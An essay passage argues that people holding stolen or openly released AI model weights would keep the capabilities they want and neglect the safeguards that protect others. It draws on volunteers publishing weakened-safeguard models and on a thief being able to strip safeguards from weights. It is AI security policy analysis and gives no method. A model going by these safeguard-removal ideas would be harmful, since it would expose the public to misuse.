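On this view, people holding a stolen model would maintain the parts that serve them and neglect the parts that protect others. No source cited here makes the full argument, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close with its point about missing pressures. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a thief could remove the safeguards from the weights and share the modified weights.

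The view explains several things the other two do not. Volunteers have published thousands of models with weaker safeguards, and many took care to keep the models capable. Huawei and Zhejiang University went to considerable expense to stop R1 discussing politically sensitive topics, so outsiders will add restrictions that matter to them. Microsoft made R1 safer for the public, but its customers would blame it for a dangerous answer. In each case, the holders did the upkeep they had an incentive to do.

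If the public had the weights, careful upkeep by most people would not prevent harm, because anyone who wanted to cause it could choose the copy with the weakest safeguards. The harm would depend more on the worst copies than on the average one. By contrast, a well-kept Pixel 4a is safe for its owner whatever happens to other Pixels. The open cooperation that helps volunteers repair a model also helps them share versions with the safeguards removed.

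One good objection is that a state might keep safeguards against misuse because it doesn't want its own employees to build weapons or fears terrorists at home. Another is that holders could find it hard to separate the two kinds of upkeep, since training a model to ignore some limits may make it less dependable in general. In that case, neglecting the safeguards that protect outsiders would eventually hurt the holder, who would then have a reason to repair them.

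The evidence for selective upkeep comes from people who downloaded open models lawfully, and most of them published what they did. Someone who holds a stolen model in secret, has no customers and answers to no regulator might maintain it better or worse, and no public count would include their repairs or show what they neglected.
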